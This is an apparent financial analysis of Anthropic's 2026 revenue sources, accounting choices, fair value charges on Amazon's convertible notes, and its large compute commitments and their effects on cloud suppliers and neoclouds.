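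The customers are independent, but Anthropic relies partly on Amazon to reach them. By Anthropic's count, more than 100,000 customers run Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and some of them might never have tried it without Amazon's sales staff. Amazon could promote its own models instead, although it would lose its fees on Claude and might annoy customers who prefer it.

No reported figure shows how much Amazon, Google and Microsoft spend on Claude for their own products and staff, but together these purchases made up less than 34 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. US accounting rules require a company to disclose every customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, and Anthropic disclosed only two, at 12 percent each. Even if both were cloud companies, the third cloud company must have provided less than 10 percent.

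That is an extreme case. If the two large customers were Copilot and Cursor, Microsoft bought about 12 percent, and Amazon and Google each bought between zero and 10 percent. The limit may not hold for 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was much larger and its mix of customers may have changed.

Even these purchases are partly funded by independent customers. Programmers pay Microsoft for Copilot, and Microsoft uses some of that money to pay for the models inside it. If Copilot subscriptions cover the cost of Claude, that money comes from the programmers and only passes through Microsoft. The critics' description fits better when a cloud company sells a product built on Claude at a loss, or buys more Claude than it needs in order to support its investment in Anthropic.

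Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales on their platforms. At the same rate, its fees for the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.3 billion. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, but the fees come out of what customers paid, so they are an ordinary sales commission. They do give the two companies another way to profit from Anthropic.

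### Gross and net revenue

The way Anthropic accounts for cloud platforms' fees also affects how large its revenue looks. Suppose a business pays $100 for Claude on a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and a $20 expense under the gross method, but only $80 in revenue under the net method.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
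| Cost of running Claude | $40 | $40 |
| Gross profit | $60 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Platform's fee, recorded as a sales expense | $20 | None |
| Profit after the fee | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

Anthropic makes $40 either way, but the gross method makes its revenue 25 percent higher in this example. It also raises the gross margin, because the fee counts as a sales expense rather than a cost of running Claude. That matters for estimates such as PitchBook's, which depend heavily on Anthropic's gross margin. But the gross method lowers the profit margin after all expenses.

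Anthropic uses the gross method and includes the fees in its expenses for sales, marketing and partners. Under accounting rules, a company records the full price as revenue if it is the "principal" in a sale, meaning broadly that it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that only arranges the sale records just its own share. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for providing the service.

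OpenAI uses the net method for its comparable sales. It told investors and employees that Anthropic's method had inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June 2026 Reuters report that 龙 cites. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors' money, so it had an interest in making Anthropic's sales look smaller. Both companies could be following the rules if their contracts with the cloud companies differ.

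OpenAI's claim is too high for 2025. Subtracting the $351 million in fees would have reduced Anthropic's revenue that year from $4.59 billion to about $4.24 billion. The claim is more accurate for the annualised revenue figure of more than $47 billion circulating in June. If 48 percent of that revenue came through the platforms and they kept 16 percent of those sales, the fees would be about $3.6 billion a year.

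In both cases, the gross method makes Anthropic's revenue about 8 percent higher than the net method would. That difference is enough to change a close comparison with OpenAI, but it is small compared with Anthropic's 47 percent revenue growth in the third quarter. The choice of method also does not affect whether the revenue is circular, because the customer in the example pays $100 of its own money either way.

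### Customers that live on investors' money

A customer that is independent of Anthropic's suppliers may still be unable to pay for Claude from its own sales. Suppose a startup charges programmers $20 a month for a coding tool and spends $30 a month per user on Claude. Its investors cover the other $10. Anthropic records $30 of monthly revenue per user, but $10 of that depends on the startup's ability to keep raising money.

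If the investors stop paying, Anthropic could lose more than that $10. The startup might raise its price or limit use of the tool, but it might also switch to another company's cheaper model, and then Anthropic would lose all $30. Cursor and Copilot could switch easily because they already offer models from several companies.

This revenue is fragile, but it is circular only if the startup's investors also supply Anthropic. For example, if Google had provided a tenth of the startup's funding, $1 of the $30 would be Google's money. The link would be closer if a cloud company gave the startup free credits it could spend on Claude.

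Anthropic's published figures do not show how much of its revenue comes from startups spending their investors' money. Morningstar reports that in April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million on an annualised basis. This suggests a broad customer base, but it implies a minimum of only $1 billion in annualised revenue, a small part of the total. It also does not show how many of those customers were profitable companies and how many were such startups.

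Anthropic has become less dependent on other companies' coding tools since it launched its own, Claude Code, in 2025. Futurum Group put Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Selling directly to programmers protects Anthropic if a company like Cursor switches models. It helps less if AI startups as a group run short of money, because they employ programmers who use Claude Code.

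### Evidence of demand from outside Anthropic

Some of the best outside evidence comes from Vercel, whose platform sends software developers' requests to the AI models they choose. In August 2026, open models processed more than half of the text on the platform, up from 13 percent in April. Yet Kitson reports that Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money developers spent there.

If both figures are for the same month, Anthropic processed less than half of the text but received about two-thirds of the money. Developers were therefore paying at least twice as much for text from Claude as they paid, on average, for the same amount of text from other models. They could easily have switched to a cheaper model, so they probably thought Claude was worth the extra cost for at least some of their work.

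In the same data, developers moved a large share of their work to open models in only four months, presumably starting with the tasks for which Claude's quality mattered least. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so the number of tasks that justify Claude's price could keep falling.

Vercel's figures record actual spending, which is usually better evidence than a survey of what companies intend to spend. But Kitson does not report how many developers they cover. People who use a model-switching service are also likely to switch more readily than a large bank or hospital would, and many of them may work for startups. Vercel sells access to many models, so it benefits when developers see a reason to use several.

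Falling prices make it harder to judge demand from revenue alone. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of quality fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Customers would have to buy 34 times as much at the new price to spend the same amount. Anthropic's own prices have fallen far less, partly because its customers keep moving to newer, better models. It cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September, so it needs 25 percent more usage of the model to earn the same revenue.

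Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told AFP that even a 90 percent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. It is far from certain that usage will keep growing that fast. Some of the growth comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a person asking a question. A company can therefore spend much more on Claude without using it for more purposes, and will keep doing so only if the work is worth the cost.

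Anthropic's shortage of compute is another sign of demand, though an ambiguous one. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which it would have had no reason to do if it had spare capacity. Sacra says this spending was the main reason that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times the cost of compute.

But Anthropic also needs compute to develop new models, and may use only a small part of its compute to serve customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the period. If Anthropic divided the short-term capacity in a similar way, it spent most of the $5.0 billion on research and training. That spending would reflect its expectations of future sales more than orders it was struggling to fill.

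## How do these deals change the profits and losses that the companies report?

The largest profits and losses linked to Anthropic in 2026 came from changes in the value of its shares, not from selling Claude or renting out compute. As Anthropic's valuation rose, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon reported tens of billions of dollars in extra profit and Anthropic reported a huge loss, though the revaluations themselves involved no cash.

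A fair value gain is a profit that a company records when it judges that an asset has risen in value. Anthropic's charge is a loss that it recorded because its debt became more valuable to the lender.

### From a higher valuation to a profit and a loss

Amazon owns Anthropic preferred shares and convertible notes, and accounts for the two differently. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, Amazon adjusts the value of the shares when it observes a new price, such as the price in a funding round, and includes the change in its profit. It re-estimates the value of the notes every quarter, but records those changes in "other comprehensive income", which is separate from profit.

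A company does not normally revalue the shares it has issued, so Anthropic records no loss when Amazon's preferred shares gain value. But the notes are a debt that grows with the value of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss.

Suppose Amazon holds one preferred share and a note that converts into one share, and the value of a share rises from $50 to $60. Before tax, the companies would record these amounts:

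| | Amazon's profit | Amazon's gain outside profit | Anthropic's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred share | +$10 | None | None |
| Convertible note | None | +$10 | −$10 |

An investor's gain on the notes comes with a matching charge at Anthropic. Amazon's $12.3 billion gain on its preferred shares would not have caused such a charge, although the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter used it in July as an example of "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge".

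Anthropic announced no new funding round in the third quarter of 2026, so Amazon adjusted the value of its preferred shares by only $39 million. In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded a charge of about $22 billion on the notes because their estimated value rose as the listing approached.

Amazon doesn't count its gain on a note as profit until the note converts into shares. In the first quarter, Amazon converted some notes and moved $4.5 billion of earlier gains into profit. By the end of September, it had about $140 billion of gains on its remaining notes that it had not yet counted as profit. Amazon can therefore report large profits from Anthropic in future quarters even if Anthropic's valuation stops rising.

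Some of that profit should appear in Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2026. Notes that Amazon held converted into 293 million shares at the listing, which would give it a gain of about $23 billion before tax at the offering price of $83. Revaluing its existing shares at the same price would add roughly $44 billion. The actual total will depend on the market price, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

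### Why the two companies valued the same notes differently

Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, about 13 times the $18 billion it had invested. Cape Fear Advisors compared that valuation with Anthropic's own accounts and converted both into a value per share:

| Security | Valued by | Total, billions of dollars | Value per Anthropic share |
|---|---|---|---|
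| Preferred shares | Amazon | 92.5 | $56.40 |
| Convertible notes | Amazon | 146.2 | $79.44 |
| The same convertible notes | Anthropic | 130.5 | $70.91 |

Amazon's values for its Anthropic shares and notes differ by about 40 percent because it accounts for them differently. The last share price it had observed was $58.90, from Anthropic's funding round in May and June. Its estimate for the notes also reflected "anticipated securities offerings", and by September investors expected Anthropic to list at a much higher price.

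The $15.7 billion gap between the companies' values for the notes is harder to explain. The notes had no market price, so each company relied on its own assumptions. Cape Fear Advisors notes that some difference is normal, because the value a borrower reports for its debt also reflects its own creditworthiness, but it found no explanation for a gap this large.

Credit risk probably explains little of the difference, because nearly all of the notes' value comes from the right to receive shares, which Anthropic can issue without cash. The companies more likely made different assumptions about the listing price or about how much to deduct because Amazon could not easily sell the notes.

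The gap matters more for Anthropic's reported results than for Amazon's. If Anthropic had used Amazon's value, its charge for the first nine months of 2026 would have been $110.0 billion instead of $94.3 billion. Amazon's profit would have been the same with either value, because it had not yet converted the notes. Both companies' estimates were below the $83 offering price, but they valued the notes seven weeks before Anthropic set that price.

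### What Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss consists of

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) reports that changes in the fair value of financing instruments made up $72.4 billion of the loss. AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), whose headline gives the loss in Singapore dollars, attributes much of it to the convertible notes.

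Without that charge, the loss was about $8.3 billion. Green put it at almost $9 billion, probably because he rounded the charge down to $72 billion, which leaves $8.7 billion.

Most of the remaining loss also came from outside the running of the business. Operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the company, including compute and staff, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17.0 billion in the first half, so its operating loss was about $0.7 billion.

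| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating expenses | −17.0 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 |
| Fair value charge | −72.4 |
| Other items after operating loss | −7.6 |
| Net loss | −80.7 |

Anthropic's reported operating profit of $974 million is almost certainly for the second quarter alone. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Its revenue had risen by about $5.4 billion from the second quarter and its operating expenses by $6.9 billion, which implies a second-quarter operating profit of about $0.9 billion. Green's figure is compatible with the $974 million because it covers a different period and includes items outside operations.

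The fair value charge does have a cost for shareholders, because Amazon will receive shares worth far more than the money it lent, leaving everyone else with a smaller part of Anthropic. But Anthropic does not have to pay $72.4 billion in cash, and the debt disappears when the notes convert.

The charge also makes Anthropic's net result a poor guide to how well the business is doing. The faster the company's value rises, the larger its loss, and a fall in its share price would give it a profit. Notes for 1.55 billion shares remained outstanding after the listing, so each $1 change in the share price will change Anthropic's result by roughly $1.55 billion.

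OpenAI reported an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to changes in the value of convertible notes and preferred shares.

### How much of Amazon's and Alphabet's profit came from these gains?

A little under half of Amazon's profit in the first nine months of 2026 came from its investment in Anthropic. Amazon reports the investment gains before tax but net income after tax, so comparing them directly overstates how much of the profit came from Anthropic.

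For example, the full headline of The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* calls the first quarter "half-built" on Anthropic. Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains for that quarter. This equals 55 percent of its $30.3 billion net income, but only 42 percent of its $39.8 billion income before tax.

The second-quarter gain was three times as large. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. According to Amazon's quarterly filing, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), $50.5 billion of this came from the preferred shares rising in value after Anthropic's funding rounds.

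| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's operating income | 23.9 | 27.5 | 28.1 | 79.5 |
| Pre-tax gains on Anthropic included in profit | 16.8 | 50.5 | Less than 0.1 | 67.3 |
| Net income | 30.3 | 62.6 | 20.7 | 113.6 |

Amazon deducted about a quarter of its first-quarter conversion gain for tax. At that rate, the $67.3 billion would be about $50 billion after tax, or 44 percent of nine-month net income. Baker put the share at roughly half.

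Amazon took part in the May round, and the round's price raised the value of the shares it already owned. Amazon therefore had a reason to welcome a high price, but independent firms led the round.

Accounting rules require Amazon to record these gains, and it disclosed them in its results. But net income can mislead someone who uses it to judge how Amazon's shops and data centres are doing. After the second quarter, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), analysts at S&P Global, warned readers to take the Anthropic gain into account when considering Amazon's unusually high earnings per share.

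The gains can also make a later quarter look worse by comparison. Amazon (2026) reported that third-quarter operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in a year. Net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of Anthropic gains.

Alphabet's results moved even more sharply. It gained $99.03 billion in the second quarter from stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). The following quarter, it lost $8.66 billion on equity securities, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating income rose 30 percent from a year earlier, but its net income fell 24 percent to $26.47 billion.

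Anthropic probably caused little of the third-quarter loss, since Amazon barely changed the value it reported for its own Anthropic shares that quarter. SpaceX is a more likely cause, because its shares had been trading publicly since June and could fall at any time.

EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that the $8.66 billion loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax. At the same tax rate, the second-quarter gain would have added about $77 billion. Baker uses that figure for Alphabet's gains from Anthropic and SpaceX and calls it about a third of the company's earnings over the last year. The figure appears to cover only the second quarter, so it leaves out the third-quarter loss and any gains in other quarters.

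Outsiders cannot say exactly how much of the $77 billion came from Anthropic, because Alphabet attributes gains "largely" to an unnamed private company in its filings. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that all of Alphabet's investments in private companies total about 31 percent of its annual revenue, so its stake in Anthropic cannot be worth more than that.

### Baker's price-to-earnings ratios

A price-to-earnings ratio is a company's market value divided by its annual profit. Fair value gains raise profit and so lower the ratio, which can make shares look cheap. Baker calculates that if the ratios were based on operating profits, Amazon's would rise from 21 to nearly 40 and Alphabet's from about 15 to 20.

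His warning is sound, but his figure for Amazon is probably too high. The gains were nearly half of Amazon's profit in the first nine months of 2026, and removing that much would almost double the price-to-earnings ratio. But the ratio normally uses twelve months of profit, and Amazon apparently had few such gains in the last quarter of 2025, so they were probably a smaller share of the twelve-month total.

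Amazon earned about $134.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Without the $50 billion of after-tax gains from Anthropic, it would have earned $84.7 billion, and its price-to-earnings ratio would be about 33.

That calculation removes the gains from Amazon's profit but leaves the Anthropic stake in its market value. Subtracting the $238.7 billion stake from the market value as well lowers the ratio to about 31, but Amazon's shares still look much more expensive than they do at 21 times earnings.

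Baker's figures for Alphabet are slightly inconsistent. If the gains were a third of its earnings, removing them would raise the ratio from 15 to about 22.5, not 20.

### How Anthropic's commitments enter the backlog

Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon adds to Amazon's backlog of undelivered sales, but not to its revenue or profit. As Amazon provides the compute, it records revenue and the backlog shrinks.

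Amazon reported a backlog of about $364 billion at the end of March 2026, mostly for AWS, its cloud business. It signed the larger Anthropic contract in April. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, puts the AWS backlog at $578 billion by the end of September.

The Anthropic contract could account for up to half of that $214 billion increase. Its contribution was probably smaller, because it amended an earlier agreement that may already have been in the March total, and Anthropic had used some of the capacity by September.

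OpenAI is another large AWS customer in which Amazon has invested. It had agreed to spend $38 billion with AWS and added $100 billion to that commitment in early 2026. Together, OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $110 billion equal about 43 percent of the September backlog, though the comparison is rough because the labs have already spent some of that money. Much of the backlog therefore depends on two labs that Amazon helps to finance, rather than on demand from thousands of unrelated businesses.

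Alphabet also includes Anthropic's cloud commitment in its total backlog, and does not name Anthropic or give a separate figure.

In 2026, Amazon's investment in Anthropic changed Amazon's reported profit far more than Anthropic's purchases changed Amazon's sales. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the annual value of Anthropic's contract with Amazon is about 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue.

### Can the gains pay for more data centres?

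A fair value gain gives Amazon no cash to spend. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon subtracted $15.6 billion of non-operating income, mostly Anthropic gains, when it calculated its operating cash flow, which was $26.0 billion. It spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment that quarter and raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt.

Amazon and Alphabet reported large profits on their investments while spending more cash than their operations brought in. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon still planned $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, largely on AI data centres. Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter.

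The gains can still help Amazon raise money. A valuable stake makes its finances look stronger to lenders, and higher reported earnings may support its share price. Both effects are hard to measure, and Amazon could probably borrow heavily even without its Anthropic stake because of its cloud business.

Amazon could turn the gain into cash by selling its shares. After the listing it held 1.94 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $161 billion at the offering price. If it paid about a quarter of that in tax, it would keep roughly $120 billion, a little over half of its planned capital spending for 2026. It would probably receive less, because selling that many shares would push the price down. The money would come from the investors who bought the shares, and Amazon would give up any later gains on them.

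## What happens if Anthropic's spending slows?

Anthropic could cut some of its compute spending quickly, but it would still owe most of what it has committed to spend. Small cloud companies that rely on borrowed money would probably suffer first, because Anthropic can leave some of their contracts and they have few other large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could absorb the lost sales, although Amazon and Google would also lose heavily on their Anthropic shares.

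### Why the published totals differ

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $518 billion in September to $900.9 billion in November. Anthropic signed new contracts in that period, but the totals also cover different things.

The lowest figure comes from the leaked draft prospectus. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) lists six partners, and their amounts add up to almost exactly that total:

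| Partner | Billions of dollars in the September draft | Could Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom equipment leases | 161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google | 111.1 | Only in limited cases |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Only in limited cases |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only in limited cases |
| SpaceX | Up to 84.5 | Largely, on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than 20 | Not reported |

Broadcom and the three cloud companies account for $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the total. That matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. AMD had also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, which could cover up to a quarter of a $20 billion order.

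Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing by adding $417 billion of commitments to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity arriving from 2028. The $417 billion is probably the total of the four firm contracts in the table, which comes to $417.1 billion when Google's minimum is updated to the October figure of $114.5 billion. Forlini dates these commitments to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic signed the Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. More likely, 31 December 2025 is the end of the accounting year, and Anthropic took on most of these commitments after that date.

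Two days later, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. This fits Kitson's October count, in which adding cancellable and planned contracts to the $417 billion nearly doubled it.

Anthropic's compute commitments totalled $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the one of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These totals include leases on buildings and equipment that Anthropic has not started to use. Many of the additions probably belong to Anthropic Direct, its programme for leasing dedicated data centres through partners that provide the land, power and buildings. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing those agreements around the end of September.

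A total higher than $900.9 billion is also defensible. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments under agreements with no fixed value. Including these payments brings the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion. The final amounts depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver, when, and on what terms.

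### How much Anthropic would still owe

The November total also includes agreements that may never lead to payments. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion came from contracts that Anthropic or the supplier could already end, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, a site or regulatory approval.

| Type of commitment, 2 November 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
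| Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 276.2 |
| Broadcom equipment leases | 161.2 |
| Other commitments without a current exit right or unmet condition | About 244 |
| Commitments with an exit right or unmet condition | 213.8 |
| Total | 895.4 |
| Estimates outside the total | 150 to 175 |

The $244 billion is the total minus the other categories, assuming that none of the cloud minimums or Broadcom leases depend on unmet conditions. About three-quarters of the total was therefore firm in early November.

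That share could fall in 2027. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional $213.8 billion was due within a year, but a year of SpaceX capacity at the full rate would cost about $37 billion. Anthropic must therefore have left most of the SpaceX rent out of the conditional category, probably because its right to cancel had not yet taken effect. If the total includes the SpaceX contracts in full, Anthropic will be able to cancel roughly another $100 billion early next year.

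The payments are also uneven. EconoTimes reports payments of $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Billions of dollars due | Average per year | Compared with annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 1.04 times |
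| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 | 1.7 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 | 0.4 times |

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion, slightly less than it owes in the first year. But it could also draw on $146.7 billion at the end of September, by Sean's calculation, which counts cash, short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. The listing and the accompanying private share sale then added about $117.6 billion before fees. The revenue shortfall therefore does not mean Anthropic will run out of money in 2027.

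The later years are a harder test. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Its other operating expenses came to about $5.7 billion, excluding the $2.0 billion non-cash charge for employees' donations. If those other expenses stay level and Anthropic pays every commitment on schedule, three simple cases show how much depends on growth:

| Annual revenue from October 2026 | First-year surplus or gap | Yearly gap afterwards | How long the money lasts |
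|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third, to $45 billion | −$48 billion | −$95 billion | Until about the start of 2030 |
| Stays at $68 billion | −$26 billion | −$72 billion | Until about the end of 2030 |
| Doubles, to $136 billion | +$42 billion | −$4 billion | Beyond 2030 |

These are rough calculations, not forecasts. They count the whole credit line as available, although *Anthropic's $895 Billion AI Gamble Could Become Wall Street's Next Debt Nightmare* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to keep at least $5.0 billion in liquid funds. They also leave out interest, new share sales and any compute Anthropic buys beyond its existing commitments. But they show that Anthropic needs to roughly double its revenue to pay for what it has already ordered, and has several years to do so. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter.

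Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic orders capacity in advance based on a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects growth to be worse only about one time in ten. It plans this way because it may be unable to pay if it orders too much, although ordering too little sends customers to competitors.

That rule is cautious if the forecast is good. But Amodei described it before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, and even the bad case in a forecast can be too optimistic when the forecast follows a year of very rapid growth. A one-in-ten risk is also large when other companies have borrowed money based on Anthropic's orders.

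### What Anthropic would cut first

Anthropic would probably first cut the short-term compute that, Rijo reports, helped push it into an operating loss in the third quarter. This would save money quickly without breaking a long contract, but would leave less capacity for training new models.

If its spending slowed, Anthropic could end its agreement with SpaceX, back out of deals with suppliers that had not met their conditions, and order less of the capacity for which price and quantity are not yet fixed. It would still have to make its minimum payments to the large cloud providers. A modest slowdown would therefore mostly affect suppliers with weaker contracts, even if customers had stopped using Claude on Amazon's servers.

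In a severe slowdown, Anthropic might be unable to pay even the minimums. Amazon and Google could insist on the full amount, but they own large stakes in Anthropic that would lose most of their value in a bankruptcy, so they might prefer to let Anthropic pay later or to accept more shares. Broadcom has already agreed to accept notes in place of some rent, so Anthropic could postpone part of that bill, though its debt would grow.

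If Anthropic sold new shares to fill the gap, existing shareholders would own less of the company, especially if the share price had fallen. Raising $50 billion at $83 a share would take about 600 million new shares, equal to 4.6 percent of those outstanding after the listing. At a quarter of that price, it would take 2.4 billion, or about 18 percent.

### The large cloud companies

If Anthropic spent less, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would grow more slowly, but their survival would not be threatened. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's minimum yearly commitments range from 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue to 4.1 percent of Alphabet's. The commitments are much larger relative to the companies' cloud businesses alone. Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment equals about 19 percent of the AWS backlog.

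The cloud companies could rent some of the unused capacity to other customers. That would be easy if Anthropic had lost business to a competitor, since the competitor would need more compute. It would be much harder if businesses had cut their spending on AI generally.

Amazon has more to lose as an investor than as a supplier. It valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, so a 50% fall would erase about $119 billion. Its contract with Anthropic is worth about $11 billion a year. A fall in the shares' value would not reduce Amazon's cash, but it would come just as Amazon needed to replace a large customer.

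The cloud companies also have less spare cash than they used to. Duprey reports that Alphabet had free cash flow of minus $9.07 billion in its latest quarter and issued $28.7 billion of senior notes. Amazon was also spending more cash than its operations brought in.

Green claims that debt paid for 32 percent of the five largest cloud companies' capital spending by mid-2026, up from 9 percent in fiscal 2024. The two companies' accounts allow a partial check, but the result again depends on whether one counts everything a company borrowed or only the capital spending that cash from its operations could not cover.

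| | Capital spending, billions of dollars | New debt as a share of it | Share that operations did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first quarter of 2026 | 44.2 | 121% | 41% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | About 51 | 56% | 18% |

A figure of 32 percent is plausible for the group, since it falls within the range in the last column. But two companies' results from single quarters cannot confirm it, and Amazon clearly borrowed more than it needed in that quarter. Still, there is good evidence that companies that once paid for data centres mainly from their profits now borrow large amounts to build them.

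Duprey names Oracle among the companies that borrowed to build for Anthropic. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future sales and negative free cash flow, so it would be vulnerable if a large AI customer failed. But its main reported AI contract is with OpenAI, and Anthropic's published commitments do not include a comparable contract with Oracle. Anthropic's troubles could still hurt Oracle indirectly by making lenders more cautious about all AI data centres.

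### Neoclouds and their lenders

A neocloud may depend on one contract for most of its future income. It uses that contract to get loans for chips and buildings, then repays the loans with the customer's rent, so it still owes interest if the customer leaves.

| Company | Contract with Anthropic | Size compared with the supplier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | $34.9 billion over six years | Not reported | Missed its construction deadline |
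| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | About 23 times its revenue each year | Must raise at least $30 billion |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion over seven years | About 39 percent of its revenue each year | A large new customer beside an established business |
| CoreWeave | Size not disclosed | Not known | Interest of $640 million a quarter |

Anthropic's deal with Lambda shows how a delay in building a data centre can make a contract weaker than its headline suggests. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, reported the six-year agreement in September. The computing capacity is in Nueces County, Texas, where Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency mining company, is developing the data centre, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026).

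By November, Lambda had missed the agreed deadline. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reports that Anthropic can now cancel but does not currently intend to. It has little reason to leave while it is paying extra for short-term compute. If demand for Claude weakened, however, Anthropic could use the missed deadline to get out of the contract. Lambda would lose an average of $5.8 billion a year, and Hut 8 would probably need another tenant.

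The same report describes about $10 billion of new commitments to Microsoft and Google, so Anthropic was adding to its contracts with the strongest suppliers in the same month it gained the right to leave a weaker one.

Nscale, a British neocloud, still has to raise most of the money for its contract with Anthropic. 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) reports that Nscale needs at least $30 billion to build the data centres. In early December, Nscale was considering postponing its own listing to the first quarter of 2027. If it fails to raise the money or misses its schedule, the contract may end.

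Even if Nscale finds $30 billion, the contract leaves it at most $14.6 billion for interest, electricity, staff and profit, unless the equipment still has value when the contract ends. Lenders may therefore ask for a high interest rate or a guarantee from a stronger company. Nscale also started small. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it "will require additional capital".

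Only $2.6 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion of contracts was active at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026), so the company had yet to start service on about 97 percent. Large customers can also cancel. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled a UK data-centre project with Nscale in October.

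Nscale is short of money and could fail to deliver even if Anthropic keeps growing. Anthropic would then lose capacity, and its customers might have to wait or go elsewhere. If Anthropic's growth slowed first, lenders would be less willing to finance Nscale, and the contract could end before Anthropic had to pay for much of it.

Akamai is safer because it has an established business delivering websites and videos and protecting them from attacks. Losing Anthropic would still be a serious setback, costing Akamai about $1.66 billion a year in expected revenue. The damage would depend on how much equipment it had already bought for Anthropic and whether other customers could use it.

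CoreWeave's exposure is harder to measure. Cape Fear Advisors found CoreWeave's connection with Anthropic in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation, but not in either company's formal filings. CoreWeave would still owe its $640 million of quarterly interest, about $2.6 billion a year, whichever customer left.

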